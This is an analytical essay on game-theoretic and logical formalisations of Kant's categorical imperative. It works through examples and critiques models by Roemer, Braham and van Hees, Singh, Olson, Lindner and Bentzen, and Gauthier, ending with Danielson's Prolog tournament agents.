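If work counts from 0, deciding whether to be a Kantian is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 1.5, 2.12 and 1.31. If it counts from 1, a Kantian never does worse than a selfish person would in the same position, and Sloev and Lianos prove that selfish newcomers cannot spread through a population of Kantians. They assume that people can recognise each other's type. (Roemer had claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, used an explicit model of evolution to show that they do not always do so.)

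The choice of zero has moral consequences. Counting from 1 means that a Kantian owes nothing extra to a neighbour who does only what suits them. That may be a sensible policy for a gardener, but Kant did not excuse people from their duties when others neglected theirs.

Other parts of how we describe an action matter as much as the zero. Ann would like to go to a concert and Ben to a film, but both would like company.

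| | Ben goes to the concert | Ben goes to the film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann goes to the concert | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ann goes to the film | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If their options are "concert" and "film", Ann and Ben have no simple Kantian equilibrium, because Ann would like everyone to choose the concert and Ben would like everyone to choose the film. Renaming the options "my favourite" and "the other's favourite" makes the game symmetric and gives it an equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 5/8 and has an expected payoff of about 1.56. Both would do better if they went to the film together, which is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Ben. The efficiency theorem does not apply because this game isn't monotone.

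Renaming the options has changed what Kantians should do, although Ann and Ben can still go to the same places with the same results. Roemer needs a rule for choosing how to describe the options, and any rule for action that mentions kinds of acts has a similar problem.

### Universalising as a taste or as a move

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put the Kantian question into preferences, where Roemer had declined to put it. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight w, between 0 and 1, to what would happen if everyone did the same:

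utility = (1 − w) × (my payoff, given what the other does) + w × (my payoff if the other did what I do).

A player with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 considers only the universalised outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 5, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5 − 4w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1. So *homo moralis* always cooperates if w is above a half and always defects if w is below a third. Between those values, the player exploits cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the same pattern that a moderate penalty for breaking promises produced.

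Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours a weight w equal to the degree of assortment in a population, meaning how much more likely people are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. This could explain why people care about universal rules. But it gives someone whose w is 0 no reason to care about them, so it loses the authority of Kant's law.

*Universalizing and The We* objects that both approaches fix the player's morality from outside, and instead makes universalising a move that players can choose. Players who universalise receive the payoff they would have had if everyone had acted as they did. This payoff is psychological, and the money or prison sentences stay the same. The game is shown below with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, where "U-cooperate" means to universalise and cooperate.

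| | U-cooperate | U-defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| U-defect | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who universalises and defects against a cooperator gets 1 instead of 5, which the paper compares to guilt. A player who universalises and cooperates with a defector gets 3 instead of 0, which the paper compares to forgiveness.

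Universalising and defecting is always worse than universalising and cooperating, so neither player does it. The game has two equilibria in which one player universalises and cooperates while the other defects without universalising. The paper sets these aside because a moral rule should require the same of everyone. In the remaining equilibrium, each player universalises and cooperates with probability (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half, and otherwise defects without universalising. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 8, the probability of cooperating falls to 2/7.

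The psychological payoff in this equilibrium is always 3, which the paper presents as some support for the old idea that virtue is its own reward. The average material payoff is 2.25, higher than for mutual defection and lower than for mutual cooperation. The paper concludes that Kant's imperative is false if it requires people to always universalise in this sense, because an autonomous agent would do so only some of the time.

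That conclusion depends on treating universalising as one option among others. For Kant it was a test that every option had to pass, and no one could opt out of it. The model also defines the move as giving a betrayed cooperator a reward of 3, so it cannot be evidence that virtue brings peace of mind.

### Is Roemer's Kantian moral or prudent?

Roemer has given different accounts of why people play the strategy they would like everyone to play. In 2015 he wrote that doing so is "motivated entirely by self-interest". Two years later he wrote that many people do it because they think it is right. He also accepted that defecting is the rational choice in a dilemma that people really face only once, and that the Kantian question makes sense where they have grounds to trust each other.

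Without that trust, the reasoning is hard to defend as prudence. If Ben will defect whatever Ann does, her wish that they both cooperate doesn't help her. In a single game between strangers, her cooperating doesn't make his cooperation more likely, even if she feels that it does.

Roemer answers that people are often "conditional Kantians", who recycle or go on strike once a large enough share of the others do. The social theorist Jon Elster calls such people quasi-moral and reserves the word "Kantian" for those who act however few others join them. The distinction can decide whether a strike lasts. Suppose that nine of ten workers are conditional Kantians. One will strike only if all nine of the others do, the next only if at least eight do, and so on down to one who needs a single companion. All ten walk out, and then the tenth, who is selfish, goes back to work. The most demanding of the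 nine now sees only eight others on strike and goes back too, then the next, until nobody is left on strike, whereas unconditional Kantians would have stayed out.

Experiments do not settle what motivates people. Roemer discusses a trust game that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues ran with 34 pairs of students. Both players start with the same sum. The first may send some or all of it to the second, the amount sent grows before it arrives, and the second may send some back. If both players were Kantians in Roemer's sense, the first would send everything and the second would return half of the enlarged total. In 11 pairs the first player sent everything, and in three of those the second returned the Kantian amount. Four pairs played the selfish equilibrium, in which nobody sends anything. Roemer concludes that he cannot reject the hypothesis that many people are Kantians. But a second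 player who likes equal shares would also have returned half.

Philosophers and economists took up these questions in a symposium on Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, which included Itai Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020). Sloev and Lianos describe the wider debate as one over whether Kantian optimisation can be rational or must rely on motives other than material gain. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer admitted that he had been ambiguous about whether his rule was rational or moral. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had also pointed out that his theory prescribes actions, whereas Kant's imperative prescribes the maxims people should apply in choosing their actions, and Roemer replied, "I presume this is correct."

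Two shopkeepers give honest change, one because cheating is wrong and the other because cheating is bad for business. They perform the same action on different maxims, and Roemer's rule can't distinguish between them.

### A game for maxims

*Constructing the Formula of Universal Law* (Braham and van Hees, 2012) presents a model that does represent maxims. It starts from a game frame, which is a collection of possible worlds with a game in each. A maxim specifies, for every world, which outcomes the agent aims at and which actions the agent is prepared to take. The model also records which maxims of different people count as similar, so we can ask what would happen if everyone acted on the same one. It then states the two parts of Kant's test as definitions.

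- **Contradiction in conception.** A maxim fails if there is some world in which it is impossible for everyone to act on it together.
- **Contradiction in the will.** A maxim that passes the conception test fails this one if there is some world in which, whenever everyone acts on it, the agent doesn't get any of the outcomes they aimed at.

Two passengers on a bus with one free seat cannot both take it, so "take the free seat" contains a contradiction in conception. Everyone at a concert can stand up to get a better view, but then nobody in the back rows sees any better, so standing up for that purpose contains a contradiction in the will. Kant thought that false promises failed in conception and that never helping others failed in the will. Whether a maxim passes depends a good deal on how fully a person states it, since "take a free seat if there are enough for everyone" passes. Philosophers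 dispute what Kant meant by a contradiction, and these definitions follow one reading.

Braham and van Hees prove that three kinds of maxim pass, and two of the three are awkward for Kant.

The least surprising kind of maxim is one that everyone can act on and that achieves its aim whatever other people do. Other people cannot defeat the purpose of a Stoic who wants only what is within his own control, or of Henry Sidgwick's strong man, who refuses to help anybody and needs no help himself.

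Utilitarian maxims also pass the test. Everyone who holds one aims at the same outcomes and is prepared to do anything that could be part of bringing them about. Their maxim therefore allows each person's part in any combination of actions that produces the best outcome, so everyone can act on the maxim and succeed.

But the proof shows only that they can succeed. Suppose two people are drowning and two rescuers can each reach one of them. Swimming to either person could be part of saving both, so the maxim allows either action. If both rescuers swim to the same person, the other drowns, even though both acted on the maxim. The maxim still passes the test, because the rescuers could have saved both people by swimming to different ones.

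Finally, the test permits what Braham and van Hees call sophisticated consequentialism, with ethical egoism as their example. A crude egoist defects in the prisoner's dilemma to get a payoff of 5. If everyone does that, everyone gets 1, so the maxim fails. A sophisticated egoist has studied game theory and aims only at an equilibrium outcome by taking an equilibrium action. In this game, that means defecting with the aim of mutual defection. If everyone does so, the egoist gets the intended outcome, so the maxim passes.

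Roemer's rule and the game frame therefore give opposite answers about the same act, though both are meant to express Kant's test. Roemer's player asks which action would have the best outcome if everyone took it. In the game frame, Braham and van Hees ask whether a maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. An egoist's purpose is hard to defeat in this way if his expectations are low enough.

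### Is the fault in Kant or in the model?

Braham and van Hees list four possible answers: their version of the will test is too weak, the troublesome maxims really fail the conception test, Kant's test does not do what he wanted, or we should apply it to more than one maxim at a time.

The utilitarian result probably reflects something in Kant's theory, because people also reach it without game theory. Tomasik observes in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative* that someone whose maxim is to choose the act with the best expected consequences would be glad if everybody adopted it. Tomasik cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who developed the point in the essay "Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?" Many of Kant's admirers already doubted that the universal law test was enough on its own. Braham and van Hees quote Allen Wood, who called the formula "radically defective".

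Requiring a maxim to succeed in every combination in which everyone acts on it, instead of at least one, would make the test stronger but not obviously better. Utilitarianism would then fail because of the two swimmers, but so would an ordinary resolution to save drowning people when one can.

The model is more at fault in the egoist's case, because it checks a maxim only against the aim that the maxim itself contains. Kant's argument about helping relied on something else the agent wants, since everyone will sometimes need help and so nobody can rationally will a world in which no one gives it. Christine Korsgaard and Barbara Herman have proposed adding such essential ends to the test. If we assume that the sophisticated egoist also wants help when in trouble, he will sometimes not get it in a world of egoists, and his maxim fails. But someone has to decide which ends are essential, and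 the result depends on that decision. A strong man who says he would rather drown than be rescued, for example, would not accept that getting help is an essential end.

The objection is harder to apply to the conception test, because everyone can always act on the sophisticated egoist's maxim. In a game with an equilibrium, everyone can take an equilibrium action, and in a game without one, the maxim allows every action.

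Van Hees and Braham (2015) keep the game frame and both tests in their published paper, and suggest "comprehensive Kantianism", which applies the universal law test to a person's whole system of maxims. This rules out some combinations of maxims that pass when tested separately. "Never lend money" passes, because everyone can refuse to lend and so keep what they have. "Borrow when short of money" passes too, because nothing in it stops other people from lending. Someone who holds both maxims fails, because if everyone did, nobody short of money could borrow.

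The sophisticated egoist can still avoid a conflict between maxims, because a single maxim can cover every world. To rule this out, a comprehensive Kantian has to argue that every rational person's system includes another maxim, such as accepting help when in need.

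## Can a theorem prover apply Kant's test?

Anyone who wants software to apply Kant's universal law test must first decide what counts as a contradiction, because Kant never made this clear. Braham and van Hees had to choose one answer for their game frame, as did the people who formalized the test in a logic.

### Four readings of "contradiction"

*Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) compares three readings of the formula. Kant's example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot.

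On the logical reading, we cannot conceive of a world in which everyone in need makes false promises. Nobody would accept such promises, so the practice would die out, and we would have to imagine people making a kind of promise that no longer exists. On the teleological reading, the conflict is with natural purposes. If promises exist to create trust, they would serve that purpose poorly if everyone in need made false ones. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the man defeats his own purpose, because a false promise won't get him money in a world where everyone in need makes them.

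All three readings forbid the false promise. They differ over natural acts, which don't depend on a convention. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so on the logical reading the practice is conceivable as a universal law. The teleological reading can rule out some natural acts by giving them purposes. Kant argued that self-love has the function of preserving life, so suicide out of self-love could not be a law of nature. But Korsgaard points out that someone who wants to die has no stake in whether that instinct works well.

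The practical reading does better with a person who murders a rival for a job. If everyone did the same, the murderer would be the next victim. Someone who wants a job wants to hold it securely, so the universal practice would defeat the murderer's purpose. Korsgaard's main argument for this reading is that Kant already held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason governs them. A person who wills that the means stop working therefore contradicts their own will. She admits that the reading has trouble with killing out of hatred and with suicide to escape misery, because people would achieve those purposes however many others acted on them.

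Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, places the contradiction elsewhere, within what a person wills. Kant's formula tells us to act only on a maxim that we can "simultaneously will" as a universal law, and most restatements drop the word "simultaneously". On Kleingeld's reading, a person must be able to will acting on the maxim and, at the same time, will that the maxim be a universal law. The false promiser can't, because he wills to get money by a false promise and also wills a world in which nobody can get money that way. In her expanded version, the universal law may instead conflict with the means to one's present and future ends, which every finite rational being wills.

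The choice of reading changes some verdicts. Kleingeld gives the example of a maxim of killing a few people, with or without their consent, whenever this would save a larger number. The maxim passes on the practical reading, because its purpose is to save more people and more would be saved if everyone acted on it. It fails on Kleingeld's reading, because willing it as a law means willing that others kill you whenever that would save more people, which conflicts with willing the means to your future ends. A defender of the maxim could answer, as Harsanyi's observer would, that such a law would improve everyone's chances of living to pursue their ends. But a programmer who adopts the practical reading accepts a utilitarian maxim that Kant's other well-known formula, about treating people as ends, seems plainly to forbid.

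Scholars have not settled the dispute. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the practical reading is less faithful to Kant's text than the logical one, and that Korsgaard misunderstood the role teleology plays for Kant. *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) defends all three older readings against Kleingeld and other critics.

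### Singh's axiom

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of Kant's categorical imperative in 1976. In his version of the universal law formula, an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This captures Kant's objection to making an exception of oneself, but it leaves out maxims and doesn't determine which acts are permissible. In 2006 Thomas Powers suggested three ways to build a Kantian machine: deontic logic, non-monotonic logic (in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion) and belief revision (which studies how to restore consistency after learning something new). Lindner and Bentzen note in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) that Powers did not work out the details.

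In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) applied Kant's test using the theorem prover Isabelle. Other researchers had already programmed Isabelle with a deontic logic in which obligations depend on context. Singh added the universal law formula as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code. She follows Korsgaard's practical reading and describes the debates over it as "close to settled", though Kleingeld and Stapleford would dispute that description.

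Her construction has four definitions and an axiom.

1. A maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. An example is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
2. A person wills the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, that person does A.
3. The maxim is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
4. The maxim fails to universalise if it is not effective whenever everybody wills it.
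5. The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that fails to universalise.

The goal appears in the definition of effectiveness but not in the definition of willing. So if two people do the same thing in the same circumstances, each wills the other's maxim, whatever their goals. This matters for one of Singh's two main applications, showing that lies are wrong and jokes are not. Following Korsgaard, she says that a lie succeeds only if somebody believes it, while a joke needs only to amuse. Suppose Ann could tell Ben the same tall story to fool him or to make him laugh. By Singh's definition, Ann cannot will the joke without also willing the lie, so obeying a ban on the lie would mean giving up the joke too.

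While developing the system, Singh found that the axiom became inconsistent if it covered maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She therefore limited it to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act and the goal. She had not seen philosophers discuss this restriction, but she argues that it makes sense because a maxim like the breakfast one could not guide anyone's action. Her experience shows that writing a theory in code can expose an unstated assumption.

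But the condition Singh printed is much stronger than her description of it. It requires "if C then G" and "if C then A" to be false in every world. An "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed only if its circumstances hold in every world, but the person never does the act or reaches the goal. Such a person doesn't will the maxim in any world, so there is no world in which everybody wills it. The maxim then fails to universalise, because "whenever everybody wills it, it is not effective" is automatically true when its first half never holds. So the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim.

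Singh's output illustrates this conclusion, though she does not draw it herself. She used Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check whether the axiom already followed from the underlying logic. The counterexample it found was a world containing one person and a maxim whose circumstances are true but whose act and goal are false.

It also explains why her machine proof that lying is wrong does not use the argument's premise that the maxim is a lie, or its premise that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody will believe it. The proof needs only the set-up, the well-formedness of the maxim and the premise that the circumstances hold. The same steps would prohibit a well-formed maxim of helping a neighbour with the shopping.

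Her other application is the murderer at the door. Korsgaard argued that such a murderer must hide his purpose, so lying to him is lying to a liar. The lie would still work if everyone told it, because he assumes that you don't know who he is. Singh wrote the parts of this argument as premises: the murderer will believe the lie, people disbelieve anyone they take to be lying, and people notice when everyone follows a maxim. Isabelle then proved that the lie is permissible, but the proof uses only two of the six premises: that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Korsgaard's solution is therefore in the file but not part of the proof. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

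If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the result is even less informative. The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, and Singh assumes that this lie is well-formed, so a proof that it is permissible shows only that her premises contradict one another. The same is true of the proof about the joke.

The mistake looks like a slip in the order of "every" and "not", and it is easy to repair. Singh presumably meant that the circumstances don't guarantee the act or the goal, so that at least one world has C without A and at least one has C without G. With that condition, her argument about lying works as she describes it. If everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and the liar's goal fails. This proof needs both of the premises that the printed proof does not use. She would have to check again that the repaired axiom is consistent. She would also need more than the axiom to show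 that jokes are permissible, since it can only prohibit acts.

### Eight tests of faithfulness

Singh also tried to make faithfulness to Kant something a machine can check. She wrote eight properties that a Kantian system ought to have and used Isabelle to prove or refute them for three systems: the underlying logic alone, her implementation of Kroy's formula, and her own axiom.

| Test | Logic alone | Kroy | Singh |
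| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The formula adds something to the logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations apply to everyone alike | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A duty to do A and B is a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It prohibits acts that cannot be universal | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It represents maxims, not just acts | Fail | Fail | Pass |
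| It can prohibit conventional acts, such as false promises | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Singh's version passes all eight tests, Kroy's passes two, and the bare logic passes none. Singh chose the tests and checked her code against them as she wrote it, so she was aiming for a full score from the start. The top test is whether a system is stronger than the bare logic, so the bare logic could not have passed it.

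Three of Singh's eight tests check whether the system can prohibit something, but none checks whether it permits anything. A system that prohibited every well-formed maxim would do well on these tests, and the axiom as printed produces such a system. A ninth test, "some well-formed maxim is permissible", would have revealed the error. Still, because Singh lists the tests, readers can see what is missing and add it, which is harder when they are told only that a program follows Kant.

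### Olson's logic of willing

Taylor Olson designed the logic in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, called FULL, partly to give a better account of effectiveness than Singh's. It also follows the practical reading. Its maxims consist of an act and a purpose, with no circumstances, because Olson worries that people would tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want. FULL has six special rules:

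- **R1.** If an act causes a result, then whenever someone does the act, the result is true.
- **R2.** Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite.
- **R3.** If one statement implies another, whoever wills the one wills the other.
- **R4.** Willing anything has preconditions, such as being alive.
- **R5.** Someone who acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose.
- **R6.** If someone acts for a purpose, the act causes that purpose.

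R6 is Olson's version of Kant's claim that whoever wills an end wills the means. The intended idea is that a rational person must at least believe the act is a cause of what they want.

To test a maxim, we suppose that the agent wills it as a universal law and also wills to act on it. The maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows. A theorem prover can in principle find a contradiction if there is one, but in a logic this rich, no program can always confirm that there is none.

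A mechanical substitution turns the maxim into a law. "Every" replaces the agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose, and "some" replaces whatever is named only in the act. For example, suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan. The corresponding law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

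The proof that Karli's maxim is wrong then runs as follows.

1. At least one other person wills to have travel money, so under the law somebody makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. So nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. So Karli's false promise does not get her the money. By R3, she wills all of this in willing the law.
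4. In willing to act on her maxim, she also wills that her false promise does get her the money, by R6.
5. By R2, she cannot will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The argument does not assume that lying is wrong, and it takes the purpose into account. Both are improvements on the program that had "do not lie" typed into it. But step 2 assumes that a single false promise anywhere destroys everybody's trust. Karli's own false promise is then enough to make promising useless, so the contradiction arises before she universalises anything. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most". If people trusted promises as long as most of them were honest, Karli's one lie would do little harm, and the contradiction would depend on the universal law. Olson's proof about murdering a rival for a job, which comes from Korsgaard, already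 depends on universalising, because the universal law makes somebody else murder Karli.

### A rule that forbids surgery

R3 causes a more serious problem. Olson explains it as the idea that someone who is committed to a state of affairs, and knows what it entails, is also committed to what it entails. But the proof about promising also applies R3 to ordinary facts, such as somebody else wanting travel money. If R3 covers such facts, it leads to a result that Olson does not discuss.

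As an example of a harmless maxim, Olson describes a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life. If the patient is Jan, the surgeon's purpose is that Jan is cured.

1. Jan is not cured yet. That is a fact about the surgeon's world.
2. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever Q is true. So it is true that if the surgeon cuts Jan in order to cure her, Jan is not cured.
3. By R3, a surgeon who wills to act on the maxim also wills that Jan is not cured.
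4. By R5, acting on the maxim means that the surgeon cuts Jan. By R6 and R1, if the surgeon cuts Jan, Jan is cured. So acting on the maxim implies that Jan is cured, and by R3 the surgeon wills that too.
5. By R2, nobody can will both. The surgery is impermissible.

Steps 1 to 3 apply to everyone, not just the surgeon. They show that anyone who wills anything wills every fact, including yesterday's murders. Since people usually act for purposes they have not yet achieved, FULL forbids nearly everything they might do on purpose, without relying on a universal law. Singh's printed axiom had the same defect for an unrelated reason.

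One repair is to add times to the formulas. "Jan is not cured at nine" doesn't contradict "Jan is cured by noon", so the surgeon can operate. But the formulas still imply, oddly, that the surgeon wills every fact on record, including that Jan was ill at nine.

The more usual repair in modal logic is to limit R3 to implications that logic alone guarantees. The surgeon then no longer wills that Jan is ill. But logic doesn't guarantee that other people want travel money or that false promises destroy trust, so the proofs about promising, murder and helping all fail.

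A compromise would let R3 use a chosen list of background facts, which the agent carries over into the imagined world. If the list includes how trust works and leaves out Jan's illness, the proof about promising succeeds and the surgeon may operate. But the list can't contain only general facts, since the murder proof needs the particular fact that someone else wants Karli's job. Somebody has to decide which facts to include, and that decision is much easier for someone who already knows which maxims are wrong. Olson says that FULL can evaluate maxims without built-in moral intuition if it has enough background knowledge. Under this compromise, moral intuition may re-enter through the choice of background facts.

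### Helping others for the sake of leisure

Kant distinguished perfect duties, which rule out particular kinds of act, from imperfect duties, which require us to adopt an end but leave some room in how and how much we pursue it. Not making false promises is a perfect duty, and helping others is an imperfect one.

In Olson's example of an imperfect duty, Karli's maxim is to never help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, if only in infancy. Karli therefore wills that she is not alive, but by R4 she must be alive to will anything, so the maxim is impermissible.

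FULL defines an obligation to do something for a purpose as a prohibition on doing the opposite for the same purpose. Because Karli may not refuse everyone help for the sake of leisure, by this definition she must help somebody for the sake of leisure. Olson states this as a corollary and reads it as "Karli must help some agents", which leaves out the purpose in the formula. Kant thought that we should help others because their ends matter, so a person who helps in order to get time off is helping for the wrong reason.

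The definition gives similar results in other cases. Since Karli may not make false promises to get travel money, she has a duty to refrain from false promises in order to get travel money. Since she may not murder Jan to be hired over her, she must refrain from murdering Jan in order to be hired over her.

The duty to help may also be impossible to fulfil. By R6, acting for leisure implies that helping causes leisure. If we include the obvious background fact that helping people does not give Karli more free time, the maxim of helping for leisure contradicts itself by R3, and is both obligatory and impermissible. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that Karli may not make it her policy never to help others for the sake of her own leisure. If the definition required only that she give up that policy, she could decide when to help, whom to help and why.

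Olson distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties by the kind of contradiction a maxim produces. If the agent wills both that the act causes the purpose and that it does not, the contradiction is in conception and the duty is perfect. If the agent wills both a precondition of willing, such as being alive, and its opposite, the contradiction is in the will and the duty is imperfect. This closely follows Korsgaard, who thought that a maxim of the first kind defeats its own purpose and a maxim of the second kind defeats a purpose essential to having a will.

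However, these two definitions don't distinguish anything in classical logic. A contradiction implies every sentence, so a maxim that produces any contradiction produces both of these. The ban on murder then comes out as both a perfect and an imperfect duty. It would be better to run the test twice, once with R4 and once without. The duty is perfect if a contradiction follows even without R4, and imperfect if it follows only with R4. With a repaired R3, this method classifies the duties concerning promising and murder as perfect and the duty to help as imperfect, as Olson intended.

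### Treating people as ends

Under Kant's formula of humanity, we must never treat anyone merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Lindner and Bentzen programmed a version of it that needs no universal laws. The user describes a situation by listing the possible acts, their consequences and causes, the goals of each act, and the people involved. A table also records whether each act or consequence affects each person for better or worse.

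An act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person for the better and none affects them for the worse. Lindner and Bentzen define treating someone as a means in two ways. The narrow definition requires that the act or something it causes affect the person and help to bring about a goal. The wide one requires only that a direct consequence of the act affect them. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

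In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. That person's death does not help to save the five, so pulling the lever is permissible on the narrow definition. On the wide definition, the person counts as a means and no goal benefits them, so pulling the lever is wrong. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to the user. The user can also change the verdict by editing the goals, because whether someone counts as an end depends on which goals are listed, not on whether the act achieves them. If the user lists the survival of the person on the side track as a goal of pulling the lever, pulling it becomes permissible on the wide definition too, even though it kills them.

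| Case | What the model records | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob kills himself to escape pain | The act affects Bob, but his death does not | Forbidden |
| Bob amputates his leg to survive | The act harms Bob, and surviving benefits him | Permitted |
| Bob gives Alice flowers so that her joy will please Celia | Alice benefits, but her happiness is not a goal | Forbidden |
| Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, meaning to keep it | The goal benefits Bob and harms Alice | Forbidden |
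| Bob lets Alice drown | He uses nobody | Permitted |

The verdict on suicide depends on how Bob's death, the model's only goal, affects him, and that entry in the table is empty. Lindner and Bentzen explain that death destroys Bob, so it cannot affect him positively. If the user enters instead that death benefits Bob by ending his pain, the program permits the suicide. People who argue over suicide disagree largely about whether death can be good for someone, and here the user answers that question before the program runs. Olson similarly objects that the whole evaluation depends on an informal and subjective notion of being affected.

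In the case of the borrowed money, the model's verdict matches Kant's, but the model contains no promise. It has an act called "borrow", a result in which Bob keeps the money, and Alice's loss. A model of Bob stealing the money from her purse could look exactly the same. Kant's explanation was that Alice could not possibly agree to what Bob is doing to her, and the model doesn't represent agreement.

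To deal with the drowning case, Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that selects, from the permitted acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice. But this turns an imperfect duty into a duty always to benefit the largest number, which leaves Bob much less freedom than Kant did. They also discuss a man who neglects his artistic talent to enjoy life, which Kant thought wrong. They acknowledge that their system cannot handle this case. They decline to recover Kant's verdict by adding art lovers to the model, because Kant regarded developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

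Lindner and Bentzen write that their goal is "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant" but to show what their interpretation can contribute to machine ethics. Singh quotes the remark to set her own project apart. By Lindner and Bentzen's standard, the missing promise may not matter much, since a household robot could avoid cheating people without knowing what a promise is. The flowers example is harder to excuse, because they acknowledge that the same principle requires a taxi passenger to make the driver's earnings a goal of the trip, and a person fighting off a murderer to aim to keep the murderer out of jail.

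## What happens when moral agents are written as programs that meet each other?

A program that applies Kant's test compares one person's maxim with an imagined world, and the result doesn't depend on how other people will really behave. Other people's actual behaviour mattered a great deal to Gauthier. Even if rational people would accept his bargaining rule, each of them might later do better by breaking the agreement. Hobbes had a character called the Foole raise this objection. Gauthier answered it in *Morals by Agreement* by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings the most utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate, even when cheating them would bring more utility, and defects against everyone else.

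Suppose people meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. If both cooperate they get 2/3 each, and if both defect they get 1/3 each. Three probabilities determine who does better:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and loses everything.

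All other meetings end in mutual defection, so everyone starts from 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 in a successful meeting with another and loses 1/3 to a cheat, for an expected payoff of 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each victim and can expect 1/3 + 2rq/3. The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to

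p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, a constrained maximiser expects 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. But if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than eleven times q. Gauthier's argument therefore works better for people who already live among cooperators than for the first few who try it. (In a review written in 1993, Elder gives Gauthier's general formulas, which allow for other payoffs.)

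The argument also requires people to be what Gauthier called translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. In Koons's (1994) version of the premise, a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if they really are one. A skilled hypocrite with a high q who seemed honest would do even better than a real constrained maximiser.

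Even among translucent people, choosing a disposition is different from acting on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps, first that it is rational to acquire the disposition because you benefit from having it, and second that once you have it, it is rational to act on it. The second step is harder to accept. David Hume described two farmers, call them Ann and Ben, whose corn ripens a day apart. If Ben has already helped Ann with her harvest, she gains nothing by helping him with his. A disposition to help may have been worth having yesterday, because it got her Ben's help, but that doesn't show that she has a reason to help today.

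The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes conditional strategies as more convincing for designing a player than for deciding how to play. Ann can reconsider her strategy once her corn is harvested, whereas a program can't reconsider its strategy after it has been submitted.

### Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built such players and ran them in tournaments. He wrote them in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer searches for what follows from them. The players meet once, and each can examine the other's program before moving.

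Gauthier's rule is to cooperate if the other player will cooperate, and otherwise to defect. The rule looks easy to program, but the program runs into trouble when it meets a copy of itself.

1. To choose a move, the first copy runs the second to find out what it will do.
2. To choose a move, the second copy runs the first.
3. That run of the first copy has to run the second again, and so on.

Neither copy ever makes a move, because each waits for the other to go first. If one program copies its opponent's move and the other plays the opposite of its opponent's move, no pair of moves is consistent with both programs.

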